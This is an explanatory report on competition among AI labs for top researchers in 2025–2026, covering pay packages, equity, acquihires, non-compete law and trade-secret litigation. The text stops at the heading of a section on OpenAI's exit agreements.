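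Kahn also mentions an anonymous memo that called Google too bureaucratic and cautious to succeed in AI. The memo later leaked, and people believe Shazeer wrote it. His actions fit that complaint, since he chose to build the product that his managers had held back. Founders can become very rich, but he could have joined an established company for more certain pay.

Noam Shazeer returned to Google in August 2024, when it licensed Character.AI's technology. Kahn reports that he is thought to have made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal. He also became a co-leader of the Gemini models, with far more computing power than Character.AI could have afforded. Because the deal brought him money, computing power and influence together, outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered to him.

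Noam Shazeer's public statement in June 2026 explains almost nothing about why he moved to OpenAI. He said that the decision had been difficult and that he was proud of his team, according to Quartz (2026). Google's reply was equally polite and thanked him for his contributions, according to The Star's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). Both statements would have been the same if he had left over a bitter argument.

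Kahn thinks money is unlikely to explain the move because Shazeer was already so rich, and he reports that current and former staff still describe Google as slow and averse to risk. Shazeer may therefore have had the same complaint as when Google would not release his earlier project. But he was now helping to run the company's most important AI programme, so if he left over caution or bureaucracy, he had failed to change them even from a very senior position. OpenAI's expected listing also gave him a chance to become much richer. Shazeer has not confirmed any of these explanations.

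### John Jumper and Andrej Karpathy

Jumper announced his move to Anthropic within two days of Shazeer's news and also gave no public reason. Kahn, a reporter who had interviewed him many times over four years, doubts that money was his main motive and suspects that he saw a better scientific opportunity. Kahn's opinion is informed, but a reporter who knows someone mainly through interviews about his science may well overestimate how much science drives him.

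Anthropic was moving towards Jumper's field. In February 2026 it announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute to use its Claude models in laboratory research (Fortune, 2026). Amodei has also said he wants the company to do more in biology. At DeepMind, Kahn found a sense that science had become less of a priority since ChatGPT arrived.

According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, DeepMind later broke up the dedicated AlphaFold team and moved some of its researchers to other work. The news came after Jumper announced his departure, so it doesn't establish that the breakup was why he left. DeepMind may have broken up the team partly because he and others were going. AlphaFold had also largely solved the problem DeepMind built it for, so a scientist looking for another problem of that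 size might have wanted to move anyway.

Pay may still be part of why Shazeer and Jumper left Google, although The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* suggests that it may not be the problem if neither prestige nor money could hold them. Google had paid both men very well, but the relevant comparison is between its next offer and the next offer from a rival that was about to go public. Jumper's Nobel Prize gave him no reason to stay, because he keeps it wherever he works.

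Karpathy is the most useful case because he discussed the choice at length before he made it. In *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*, an interview that the podcast No Priors released on March 20, 2026, the host asked Karpathy, who had been at OpenAI twice and was then independent, why he was not working at a frontier lab.

Andrej Karpathy gave several reasons for staying outside the frontier labs. He said that people inside a lab have a large financial stake in a technology that could change the world dramatically, and that they feel pressure to say some things and avoid others. He also doubted that employees would have much influence once the stakes became really high, since they can offer ideas but do not control the company. But he admitted in *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI* that an outsider's judgment begins to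 drift because the labs do their most advanced work in secret. He thought it might be best to move back and forth, and he sounded open to working inside a lab for a while.

Two months later he joined Anthropic. In announcing the move, he said that the next few years at the frontier would be especially formative and that he wanted to get back to research and development, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). He was to start a team that would use Claude to speed up research on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text. This work closely resembled his own project, AutoResearch, in which AI agents run experiments on small models without a person directing each step. At Anthropic he could try the idea with far more computing power.

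Karpathy's stated reasons deserve more weight than most because he gave them when he had no new employer to please. Access to secret work and the chance to pursue his own project at scale explain the move well. But he had described having a financial stake as a problem, and he then presumably accepted one. He has not said publicly how he weighed that, or whether he would have moved for an ordinary salary.

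### Are top researchers past caring about money?

In February 2026, an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder raised the idea that the best AI researchers no longer care about money. Some researchers do talk that way. One OpenAI researcher who turned down tens of millions of dollars from Zuckerberg told The Information, for its article *Inside the Great AI Talent Auction*, that many early OpenAI staff were already financially independent. The researcher said that when such people see a $25 million offer, they think about how tax will take half of it.

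For someone who already has $100 million, an extra $12.5 million adds only an eighth to their wealth and may not be worth a worse job, though it would transform the life of someone with $100,000 in savings. But the researcher still cared enough about money to work out what the offer was worth after tax. The researcher also owned a stake in OpenAI, whose valuation had risen from under $20 billion to $260 billion in four years, and so could still get richer after turning Meta down.

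Researchers who leave highly paid jobs at Meta for a start-up may still be motivated by money. TechCrunch's *Meta's loss is Thinking Machines' gain* describes several who joined Thinking Machines, which had grown to about 140 people despite its losses. It suggests they moved because equity in a company valued at $12 billion could still multiply in value. They accepted more risk for a larger possible reward, and they may also have liked the work better.

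Wealth does not always make people feel secure, either. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that clients with a lot of equity often ask what would happen if their good fortune ended. Some researchers fear that AI will soon do more of their work, and think they should earn as much as they can before then.

The idea best fits people like Shazeer, who are so rich that another pay package would change little about how they live, though outsiders can't rule out money as a motive even for them. It fits a recent recruit with no vested equity much less well, and labs have far more people in that position than people as rich as Shazeer. When OpenAI offers such a recruit several years' pay to come back, money may well decide the matter, even if the recruit's farewell post gives another reason.

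## How do labs bid for researchers and keep the ones they have?

In the summer of 2025, Meta ran the most expensive hiring campaign the industry had seen. Other labs had to decide whether to pay more, change their terms or trust their staff to refuse Meta's offers.

### Meta's campaign of 2025

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that disappointed many developers. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, call the release disastrous and see it as the reason Mark Zuckerberg rebuilt Meta's AI organisation. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run the new Meta Superintelligence Labs.

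Zuckerberg listed the researchers he wanted and approached many of them himself. He visited some at home, occasionally bringing homemade soup, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the training company DeepLearning.AI. The article reports that Meta offered people at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and elsewhere as much as $300 million over four years. The offers included large cash bonuses and money to replace the equity recruits would forfeit by leaving.

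The best-known figure for Meta's offers comes from a competitor, OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses, with even more in annual pay. Meta told its own employees that total packages reached $100 million for only a few leadership posts, according to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), a Chinese report on a later departure. Lucas Beyer, one of the three people Meta recruited from OpenAI's Zurich office, wrote on X that they had not received $100 million signing bonuses and called the story fake news. Altman had reason to make the offers sound mercenary, while Meta had reason to play them down because its existing engineers might ask for the same.

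Reports of a $1.5 billion offer to Andrew Tulloch deserve more caution. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* (杨, 2026), that total assumed the highest possible bonuses and very strong growth in Meta's share price. A Meta spokesman called the Journal's description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch refused the offer, and nobody has disclosed what he accepted when he joined Meta a few months later.

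The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, also refused at first, turning down about $125 million over four years. He then met Zuckerberg and accepted about $250 million. Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's work on AI models, reportedly got several hundred million dollars over several years. To keep him, Apple would have had to pay him more than any of its leaders except the chief executive, and it declined to make a counter-offer.

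Altman said at first that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. But in late June Meta hired Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, according to Fortune (2025). Yu had led OpenAI's Perception team, and Zhao had helped create both ChatGPT and o1, the company's first reasoning model. By late July, Fortune had counted more than a dozen former OpenAI employees who had joined Meta's AI unit in two months. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's executives said the departures felt like a burglary.

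Some recruits left almost at once. Gizmodo, citing Wired and Business Insider, reported that at least eight people had left the unit within two months, and that two had returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. The eight included researchers, engineers and a senior product leader. Meta responded that some people always decide to stay in their old jobs during an intense recruiting drive.

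Zhao nearly left too, according to the Financial Times, which reported that he threatened to return to OpenAI and signed the paperwork. Four people told the newspaper that Meta responded by giving him the title of chief AI scientist. Meta's spokesman said that Zhao had been a co-founder of the unit and had held a leadership role from the start, which The Decoder notes does not contradict the report. If the report is right, Zhao improved his position by credibly threatening to leave only weeks after Meta hired him.

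No public count shows how many of the 2025 recruits are still at Meta. Zuckerberg's memo announcing the unit named eleven important hires, including Yu, who said in August 2026 that he was leaving to start a company. Pang had also left by then, and Tulloch announced his departure in September. But Meta was still hiring. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that five of Thinking Machines' founding group had moved to Meta, and Luke Metz joined in August.

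The people who left Meta did produce work while they were there. During Yu's fourteen months at the company, his team released the reasoning model Muse Spark and models that generate images and video. It is less clear whether this work was worth the money. 杨 describes Meta's recent models as competitive, but Kan and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the frontier increasingly felt like a race between OpenAI and Anthropic.

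### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

OpenAI chose to pay more. In August 2025 it gave its research and engineering teams one-time bonuses, some worth several million dollars, according to CTech, an Israeli business site citing the Wall Street Journal. The DeepLearning.AI article gives $1.5 million as the largest retention bonus, so these may be different payments.

OpenAI's equity grants cost far more than the bonuses. Its stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), for a total of about $6 billion, or 46 percent of revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* compares that share with about 15 percent at Google before it went public and an average of about 6 percent across 18 technology companies.

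Paying employees in shares uses no cash, but each existing share becomes a smaller part of the company. OpenAI's $6 billion in stock pay was 1.2 percent of the $500 billion at which investors valued the company in October 2025, so the burden on other shareholders was lighter than the percentage of revenue suggests. A company can afford to be generous with shares as long as its investors expect enormous growth.

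In December 2025, OpenAI also dropped its rule that new staff had to work there for six months before any of their equity vested, or became their own, according to TechSpot. In the earlier example of a grant of 4,800 shares over four years, a researcher who left after eleven months got nothing because of the one-year cliff. With no cliff, she would keep 1,100 shares.

Removing OpenAI's one-year vesting cliff makes its job offers safer to accept, particularly for someone who is giving up unvested equity elsewhere and fears that the new job won't work out. Employees also lose less equity by leaving in the first few months. OpenAI apparently judged that easier recruitment would outweigh early departures. In *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, written for Carta, which manages share records for start-ups, Walker (2025) doubts that the change will spread to start-ups in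 general.

Anthropic refused to match individual offers. Dario Amodei said on a podcast in the summer of 2025 that the company assigns each candidate a level and does not negotiate it. According to Burleigh, he said that you should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg "throws a dart at a dart board and hits your name". He called the episode a unifying moment for the company.

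This policy also has practical advantages. If a lab matches outside offers, all its employees have a reason to seek one, and some will prefer the offer they get. Matching also becomes expensive once colleagues find out. Suppose a lab with 1,000 researchers pays one of them an extra $20 million a year to stay, and the others then demand, and get, an average of $100,000 more a year. Their raises would cost about $100 million a year, five times as much as the original raise.

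Anthropic could hold out more easily than most employers, though, because its employees' equity was rising in value. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September, so an employee with $10 million of equity at the first valuation had nearly $30 million at the second. A lab whose valuation was flat would probably have lost more people under the same policy.

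xAI used a similar argument to recruit. Elon Musk called Meta's offers "insane" and told candidates that xAI's shares had more room to grow, and his company hired more than a dozen researchers and engineers from Meta.

### What labs were paying by late 2026

Anthropic's staff cost $1.7 billion in one quarter, or about $107,000 per employee per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That is nearly $1.3 million a year for each of about 5,300 people, including those in sales and administration. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) describes the money as wages, but a staff bill usually includes equity, so employees probably received much less in cash. Companies generally record equity at its value when they grant it, so the bill also excludes most of what early staff gained as the shares rose.

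Chinese companies compete for researchers in much the same way. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes several tiers of pay, based on 2026 interviews with recruiters and staff. Dollar amounts here use a rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Group | Pay in yuan | Pay in dollars | Number of people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading scientists | Over 100 million a year | Over $15 million a year | A few in each company's model team |
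| Well-known researchers at large companies | Over 10 million a year | Over $1.5 million a year | 10 to 20 per company |
| Top new graduates | 5 million or more a year | $750,000 or more a year | Dozens per company |
| Other front-line researchers | 2–3 million a year | $300,000–$450,000 a year | The largest group |
| Doctoral interns on core projects | 5,000–6,000 a day | $750–$900 a day | Not given |

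Pay has risen fastest, or at least most visibly, in the lower tiers. Front-line researchers now regard 2 million yuan as an acceptable minimum, about double the figure a year earlier. Two years ago, doctoral interns earned around 10,000 yuan a month, and some now earn that in two days. These figures come from people who gain when pay looks high, since recruiters usually earn a percentage of it and researchers can quote it in their next negotiation.

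ByteDance, which owns TikTok, lost nearly 70 key technical staff from its Seed research division in 2025. At the end of that year it raised its spending on bonuses by 35 percent, increased its budget for pay rises, and lifted the maximum salary for each grade. It also gives its AI staff "Doubao shares", named after its chatbot. The shares now have a stated price, and staff have a chance to sell them back to the company and can choose to take more of their pay in them. This gives employees of a large company something closer to a stake in an AI start-up.

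ByteDance also tries to limit the disruption from departures. One employee said that Seed keeps two similarly skilled teams in its most important research areas, so that the second can take over if a competitor hires the whole of the first. Paying for a second team can be less wasteful than letting a project stall.

Tencent offers seniority as well as money. A recruiter can tell a researcher that they would be one of hundreds at OpenAI but in charge of a whole area at a Chinese company. Another company gives new recruits a signing bonus of three months' pay if they start within a week, or two months' pay if they start within two weeks, which leaves them little time to collect rival offers. One large company uses a more hostile method, according to a member of its staff. It lists a competitor's ten most important people, tries to hire each of them, and offers to find investors for any who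 would rather start a company.

### Why a lab might pay one person $100 million

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing. If one researcher makes that spending 1 percent more productive, the lab gets the equivalent of an extra $100 million of computing every year. The lab could pay the researcher $50 million and still gain much more than it paid.

Meta planned to spend about $70 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025. Its largest reported pay package for a researcher, $300 million over four years, averages $75 million a year, or about 0.1% of that amount. However much a lab spends on other things, the pay is justified only if the researcher's work is worth at least that much to the lab.

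The calculation also assumes that the whole gain is due to one person. If ten people found the improvement together, any of whom could have been replaced, the lab should not pay each of them $100 million. It should compare each researcher with whoever it would have hired instead. If the next-best candidate would have achieved a gain of 0.8 percent, the star adds only 0.2 percent, or $20 million a year. An employer can seldom measure this difference, even afterwards, because it never sees the training run that the other candidate would have designed.

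The second assumption is that rivals won't copy the improvement soon. If they do, the lab still trains its models more cheaply, but it loses its advantage, and competition will probably force it to pass much of the saving on to customers. The lab might also have got the idea without paying for it by waiting for someone else to find it.

Researchers change jobs so often that a recruit's best ideas seem unlikely to stay exclusive for the full four years of a pay package. If they stay exclusive for only six months, a four-year package based on their value is far too large. 智能涌现 describes how researchers carry training "recipes" from one company to another, and how some give away their team's methods in job interviews before accepting an offer. One of its examples is Zhou Chang, who worked at Alibaba on training models that handle text, images and video. ByteDance hired him in 2024, reportedly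 for over 10 million yuan a year, and he helped it make a breakthrough that led to its video model Seedance. ByteDance has since lost people of its own.

A lab that has fallen behind may pay for a researcher mainly to catch up, even if other labs already have that researcher's knowledge. Hiring a researcher also deprives a competitor of that person, which can be worth paying for from the lab's point of view but gains the industry as a whole nothing.

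### Listed shares or private shares

The headline value of a pay package is a poor guide to how much a researcher can spend. For example, a listed company might offer $40 million in shares over four years, vesting in equal quarterly amounts that the researcher sells immediately. A private lab might offer shares worth $60 million at its latest valuation, vesting over the same period with a one-year cliff, but allow no sales during those four years. For simplicity, this example assumes that the listed company's share price stays constant.

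| What happens | Listed company | Private lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher leaves after six months | $5 million in cash | Nothing |
| Researcher leaves after one year | $10 million in cash | $15 million on paper |
| Stays four years, private valuation unchanged | $40 million in cash | $60 million on paper |
| Stays four years, private valuation triples | $40 million in cash | $180 million on paper |
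| Stays four years, private valuation falls by three-quarters | $40 million in cash | $15 million on paper |

If the last three outcomes are equally likely, the private shares are worth $85 million on average, more than twice as much as the listed ones. But the researcher has a one-in-three chance of ending up with less than half of what the listed company would have paid. Someone who is already rich can take that risk more easily than someone with a mortgage. Someone who doubts they will stay a year should prefer the listed shares.

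OpenAI and Anthropic staff faced roughly this choice when Meta tried to recruit them in 2025. Meta could offer cash and shares that recruits could sell on any trading day, while the private labs offered equity that might multiply in value.

### Buying a company to get its people

Sometimes the person a lab wants runs a start-up. If the founders resign, their investors may lose most of their money and sue, and the founders lose the value of their shares. In an acquihire, the lab pays enough to satisfy the investors and hires the people it wants. It often licenses the start-up's technology instead of buying the company, so it doesn't take on most of the remaining staff or obligations. This may also help it avoid a full antitrust review.

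Google's deal with Character.AI in August 2024 is the standard example of hiring a start-up's researchers through a licensing deal. Google paid a reported $2.7 billion, officially for a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's existing technology, which Character.AI could keep using. Character.AI used the money to buy out its investors at about two and a half times the company's 2023 valuation. Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and about 30 of their roughly 130 colleagues then took jobs at Google. If the licence was worth nothing to Google, the company paid around $85 million for each person who moved.

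The hundred or so employees who stayed did comparatively well. They reportedly received money for their shares and came to own the company together, and its general counsel became interim chief executive. But the company had lost its founders and much of its research team. It largely stopped building large models from scratch, relied more on other developers' models, and faced lawsuits over its product from the families of teenage users.

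Staff at Windsurf, a start-up that made a coding tool, fared worse. In July 2025 a planned sale to OpenAI for about $3 billion fell through, and Google immediately paid $2.4 billion for a licence and hired the chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 others. Many of the around 250 people who remained, especially recent hires, reportedly stood to get little or nothing. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, bought what was left of the company and promised that every employee would share in the proceeds. Within about three weeks it laid off 30 of them and offered the rest nine months' pay to leave if they did not want to work very long hours.

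In a third form of deal, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI. Kan and colleagues argue that Meta really wanted Wang and the best people from Scale's safety and evaluation team. Scale's shareholders, including staff with vested equity, received a large payout and kept their shares. But some of Scale's biggest customers were Meta's rivals and did not want a supplier nearly half owned by a competitor. Google and OpenAI pulled back, and a month after the deal Scale cut 200 jobs, about 14 percent of its workforce.

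Employees' payouts therefore depend heavily on how the buyer and the founders divide the money, and most employees have no say in that. An engineer who joins a start-up for its equity is betting that the founders will stay, or at least insist on a fair share for everyone if they leave.

Recruits are not always secure in their new jobs either. In late June 2026 Meta hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, three co-founders of the AI safety start-up Virtue AI, and other members of its staff. 전 (2026, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*) reports that Meta let the recruits go about three months later. Meta blamed a clash of working styles and told Gold (2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*) that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned".

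### Can a lab hire for commitment?

Amodei said in 2025 that Meta was trying to buy belief in the mission, which money could not buy. A year later, according to Axios' source, he worried that his own recruits were coming for the money. People online found this funny, since a company that pays the most should expect to attract people who want to earn the most. The engineer and writer Gergely Orosz pointed out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI lab, including OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries*.

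Anthropic tries to identify such people with a culture interview that every candidate takes. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* reports that interviewers asked one applicant how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script, which may be why other applicants remember a milder question about safety and revenue. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral dilemma they have faced.

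Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said the company has held culture interviews since its first day. Two former employees told Axios that the question about the stock is newer, and posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, suggest that candidates were hearing it in 2025. The company therefore seems to have added the question as its equity became valuable enough to attract people by itself.

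Candidates can easily lie when answering this question. One person wrote on Blind that they had admitted they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and the interviewer did not seem to like it. A less honest candidate who cared more about money would have claimed not to mind. Some applicants to top AI companies already pay thousands of dollars for coaching and practice interviews, so the expected answer is unlikely to stay secret. The interview may therefore be better at screening out honest candidates than greedy ones.

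A lower salary would be a better test of commitment, because candidates would have to give up money to accept it. Anthropic's early recruits passed such a test if they turned down better-paid or safer jobs elsewhere. But a lab that paid well below its rivals today would also lose committed people who have families to support or who think they should be paid what they are worth. Amodei has pledged to give away 80 percent of his wealth, and a lab could in principle look for recruits willing to do the same, though pledging money is much easier than giving it away.

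The interview may still do some good, because employees who were told before joining that the company might sacrifice its share price for safety have less reason to feel cheated if it does. So far this has not been tested. Anthropic lost government contracts when it refused to give the American military unrestricted use of its models, but Axios notes that its app then reached the top of the American download charts, and it is not clear that the refusal hurt the company overall.

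## What can law and contracts do to stop people leaving or speaking?

A lab that can't persuade a researcher to stay may still be able to make leaving slow or risky. Its most direct tool is a non-compete, a contract term that bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. Whether the lab can use one depends mainly on where the researcher works.

### Non-competes in the United States

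Non-competes have been void since 1872 in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. Since 2024 an employer also breaks the law by trying to enforce one there, even if the employee signed it in another state. The main exception is that people who sell a business can agree not to compete with it. A lab that chooses an acquihire instead of buying a start-up outright may therefore give up the only kind of non-compete it could have enforced against the founders.

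In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal competition regulator, issued a rule that would have banned nearly all non-competes nationwide. A judge in Texas set it aside that August, before it took effect. District courts found that the agency had no authority to make the rule and had acted arbitrarily, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The FTC gave up defending the rule in September 2025, as the law firm Paul Weiss reported, and removed it from the federal code in February 2026.

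State law therefore again determines whether non-competes are enforceable, though the FTC can still pursue individual employers, as Husch Blackwell explains. Researchers in San Francisco lost no protection when the federal ban failed. But in Texas, where SpaceX has its headquarters, judges still enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable.

### Google DeepMind and British reform

British courts also enforce some non-competes. An employer has to show that the restriction protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, length and area, according to Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform*. Few employees want to pay for a court case to find out whether their non-compete is enforceable, so even one that a judge would reject can deter someone from joining a competitor.

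Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using non-competes of six months for some London staff and up to a year for senior researchers. Some spent the time on garden leave, drawing full pay but unable to work elsewhere. Google told Business Insider that it used non-competes selectively and that its contracts were "in line with market standards". TechSpot reported that one former employee called a year "forever in AI" and said few companies will wait that long for a new hire. It also reported that some staff had considered moving to California to escape the restriction.

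DeepMind pays a modest price, a year's salary, to keep a researcher's knowledge from a rival until much of it is out of date. The practice may also inflate DeepMind's retention rate, the second highest in SignalFire's comparison, because some people may have stayed rather than wait a year to join a rival.

In 2020 British ministers proposed making employers pay leavers for the length of any non-compete, and in 2023 they proposed a three-month limit instead, but they never legislated for it, according to the law firm Blake Morgan. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) reopened the question. One option would ban non-competes below a salary threshold and limit the rest to three months, according to Hausfeld's *Rethinking non-compete clauses*. AI researchers earn far more than any likely threshold, so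 the limit would matter more to them than the ban.

In September 2026, 22 founders and executives, many of them from AI start-ups, signed an open letter calling for change. Inherent Laboratories, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, published the letter. Ten days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, promised a law on non-compete clauses and said some companies had gone "too far", as James (2026) reported in *Non-compete clauses which 'trap' workers to be prevented under new law*. He gave no details, and the Budget later that month added little, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

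A ban on non-competes might change less than the founders hope. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, predicts that employers will rely on garden leave instead. A researcher with a twelve-month notice period remains an employee throughout it, so a law that only covers the period after employment ends would not help. The founders anticipated this and asked ministers to curb long notice periods too, as Koopman (2026) reported in *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*. However, employers have to pay for garden leave, whereas they can impose a non-compete for free. DeepMind can easily afford garden leave, but many smaller employers could not.

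### Did California's rule help its technology industry?

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson gave California's rule much of the credit for Silicon Valley in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999). He compared the Valley with Route 128, a cluster of technology companies near Boston that had once been a serious rival. AnnaLee Saxenian had argued a few years earlier that the Valley pulled ahead because of its open, job-hopping culture. Gilson thought the law had made this culture possible, because Massachusetts judges enforced non-competes while Californian engineers could take what they knew to the next company. Each employer wanted to keep its own people, but all of them gained from being able to hire from the others. The British founders made the same argument in 2026, calling labour mobility "a classic collective action problem" (quoted by Koopman).

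In 2006 the economists Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested part of Gilson's theory with monthly survey data on college-educated men in the computer industry. Men in Silicon Valley and California's other computer clusters changed employers considerably more often than men in clusters outside the state, which suggests that the cause was something about California and not just the Valley. But Californians in other industries changed employers no more often than other Americans, although the same law covered them. The law may increase job changes only where rival employers are nearby and eager to hire.

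Michigan provided a cleaner test in 1985, when its legislature replaced the state's antitrust law and, apparently by accident, repealed a ban on non-competes. In a 2009 study, Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to compare Michigan's inventors with those in states where non-competes remained unenforceable. Job changes in Michigan fell by about 8 percent relative to those states, and by more among inventors with narrow specialities. A later study by Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming found that Michigan's inventors also became more likely to move to states where non-competes had no force. Some DeepMind staff considered a similar move to California.

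Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found that job changes then rose by 11 percent and new hires' pay by 4 percent.

The effect on innovation is harder to measure. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei studied changes in many states' laws and estimated that a typical move towards stricter enforcement of non-competes reduced patenting by 16 to 19 percent over the next ten years. Jessica Jeffers, however, found that established companies invested more when non-competes became easier to enforce, presumably because they expected to keep the people they trained, but that fewer new companies started up.

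This is good evidence that non-competes reduce job changes and discourage start-ups. It is much weaker evidence that California's law created Silicon Valley, which also had Stanford University, military contracts and venture capital. Patents are also a poor guide to frontier labs, which keep most of their best ideas secret. If researchers can leave freely, a lab has more reason to hide its results from its own staff, and nobody seems to have measured how much that slows research.

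### Trade secrets and xAI's suit against OpenAI

Employees in California can take their skills to a rival, but not their employer's trade secrets. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Source code, the settings for a training run and the results of a failed experiment can all qualify, but a researcher's general skill and judgment, which may be worth more, cannot. The Act also forbids judges to block someone from taking a job merely because of what that person knows.

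xAI tested how far this protection goes. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had poached its employees and encouraged them to steal confidential information, including source code. It pointed to eight people who had left for OpenAI at around the same time.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026). xAI had not described anything OpenAI did to induce a theft, or any use of stolen secrets by xAI's former employees once they worked at OpenAI. Even if some of them had taken files, xAI had sued the wrong party, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

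xAI's second attempt centred on one engineer, Xuechen Li, and a presentation connected with his recruitment. On June 15 Lin dismissed that as well. She reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. This time she did not let xAI amend its complaint, so only an appeal could revive the case. xAI also has a separate suit against Li himself, who denies wrongdoing, according to Konduparty (2026).

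Lin's reasoning protects a lab's ability to ask candidates what they have worked on. Every lab does this, and nearly all hiring between rivals would be at risk if a judge treated the question as an invitation to steal. But Lin decided the case before xAI could demand OpenAI's internal documents. A company usually needs a rival's internal documents to prove that the rival used its secrets, and it now has to find convincing signs of misconduct without them.

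In 2017 Waymo, Google's driverless-car company, sued Uber over Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to found a start-up that Uber soon bought. Uber settled during the trial for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and received an 18-month prison sentence, but Donald Trump pardoned him before he served it. Waymo had a record of the downloads, which is much better evidence of theft than eight resignations in the same few months.

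### Agreements between employers

Labs would save a great deal of money if they agreed not to recruit from each other. Such a no-poach agreement is illegal in the United States unless it is a necessary part of a legitimate joint project. Prosecutors do not have to prove that it lowered anyone's pay.

Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and several other companies made a series of agreements from about 2005, mostly promising not to cold-call each other's employees. In 2007 Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, complained to Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, that a Google recruiter had contacted an Apple engineer. Google fired the recruiter, and Jobs replied to the news with a smiley face.

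The Justice Department sued six of the companies in 2010, and they promised to stop but paid no fines. About 64,000 employees then brought their own case, and their expert estimated that they had lost around $3 billion in pay. Three companies settled for $20 million, and in 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled for $415 million, after the judge rejected a smaller sum as too low. The settlements came to about $6,800 per employee before lawyers' fees, so the companies may well have saved money overall.

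A lab can still decide not to hire from a rival, as long as the two do not agree on it. Investment by one lab in another makes such an agreement easier to reach. In 2025 the European Commission fined the food-delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for conduct that included a no-poach agreement, made while Delivery Hero owned a minority stake in Glovo. Google also owns part of Anthropic, but a secret no-poach agreement between them is very unlikely, because Anthropic has recruited more of the people leaving DeepMind than any other company in Zeki's count.

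Stephan (2026) points out in *A Competition Law Perspective on Why Non-Compete Clauses in Employment Contracts* that European competition authorities treat no-poach agreements as harmful by their nature, while non-competes in employment contracts generally escape competition law. The distinction can look odd to a researcher, because DeepMind may not ask a rival to refrain from hiring her for a year, but it can use her employment contract to stop her from joining that rival for just as long.

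Regulators have also looked at acquihires, because these deals can remove a competitor as effectively as a merger. In the United States, companies must notify the government before large purchases of shares or assets. Hiring people doesn't count as such a purchase, and a non-exclusive licence generally doesn't either, which helps explain why labs choose that kind of licence.

The leading decision on whether merger law covers hiring a company's team comes from Britain. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot start-up, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and paid about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence. That September the Competition and Markets Authority ruled that a team and its know-how can amount to a business, so it could review the deal as a merger. It cleared the deal because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss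 to matter much. American officials reportedly opened an inquiry into Google's deal with Character.AI in 2025. No regulator is publicly known to have blocked or reversed a deal of this kind by a frontier lab.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

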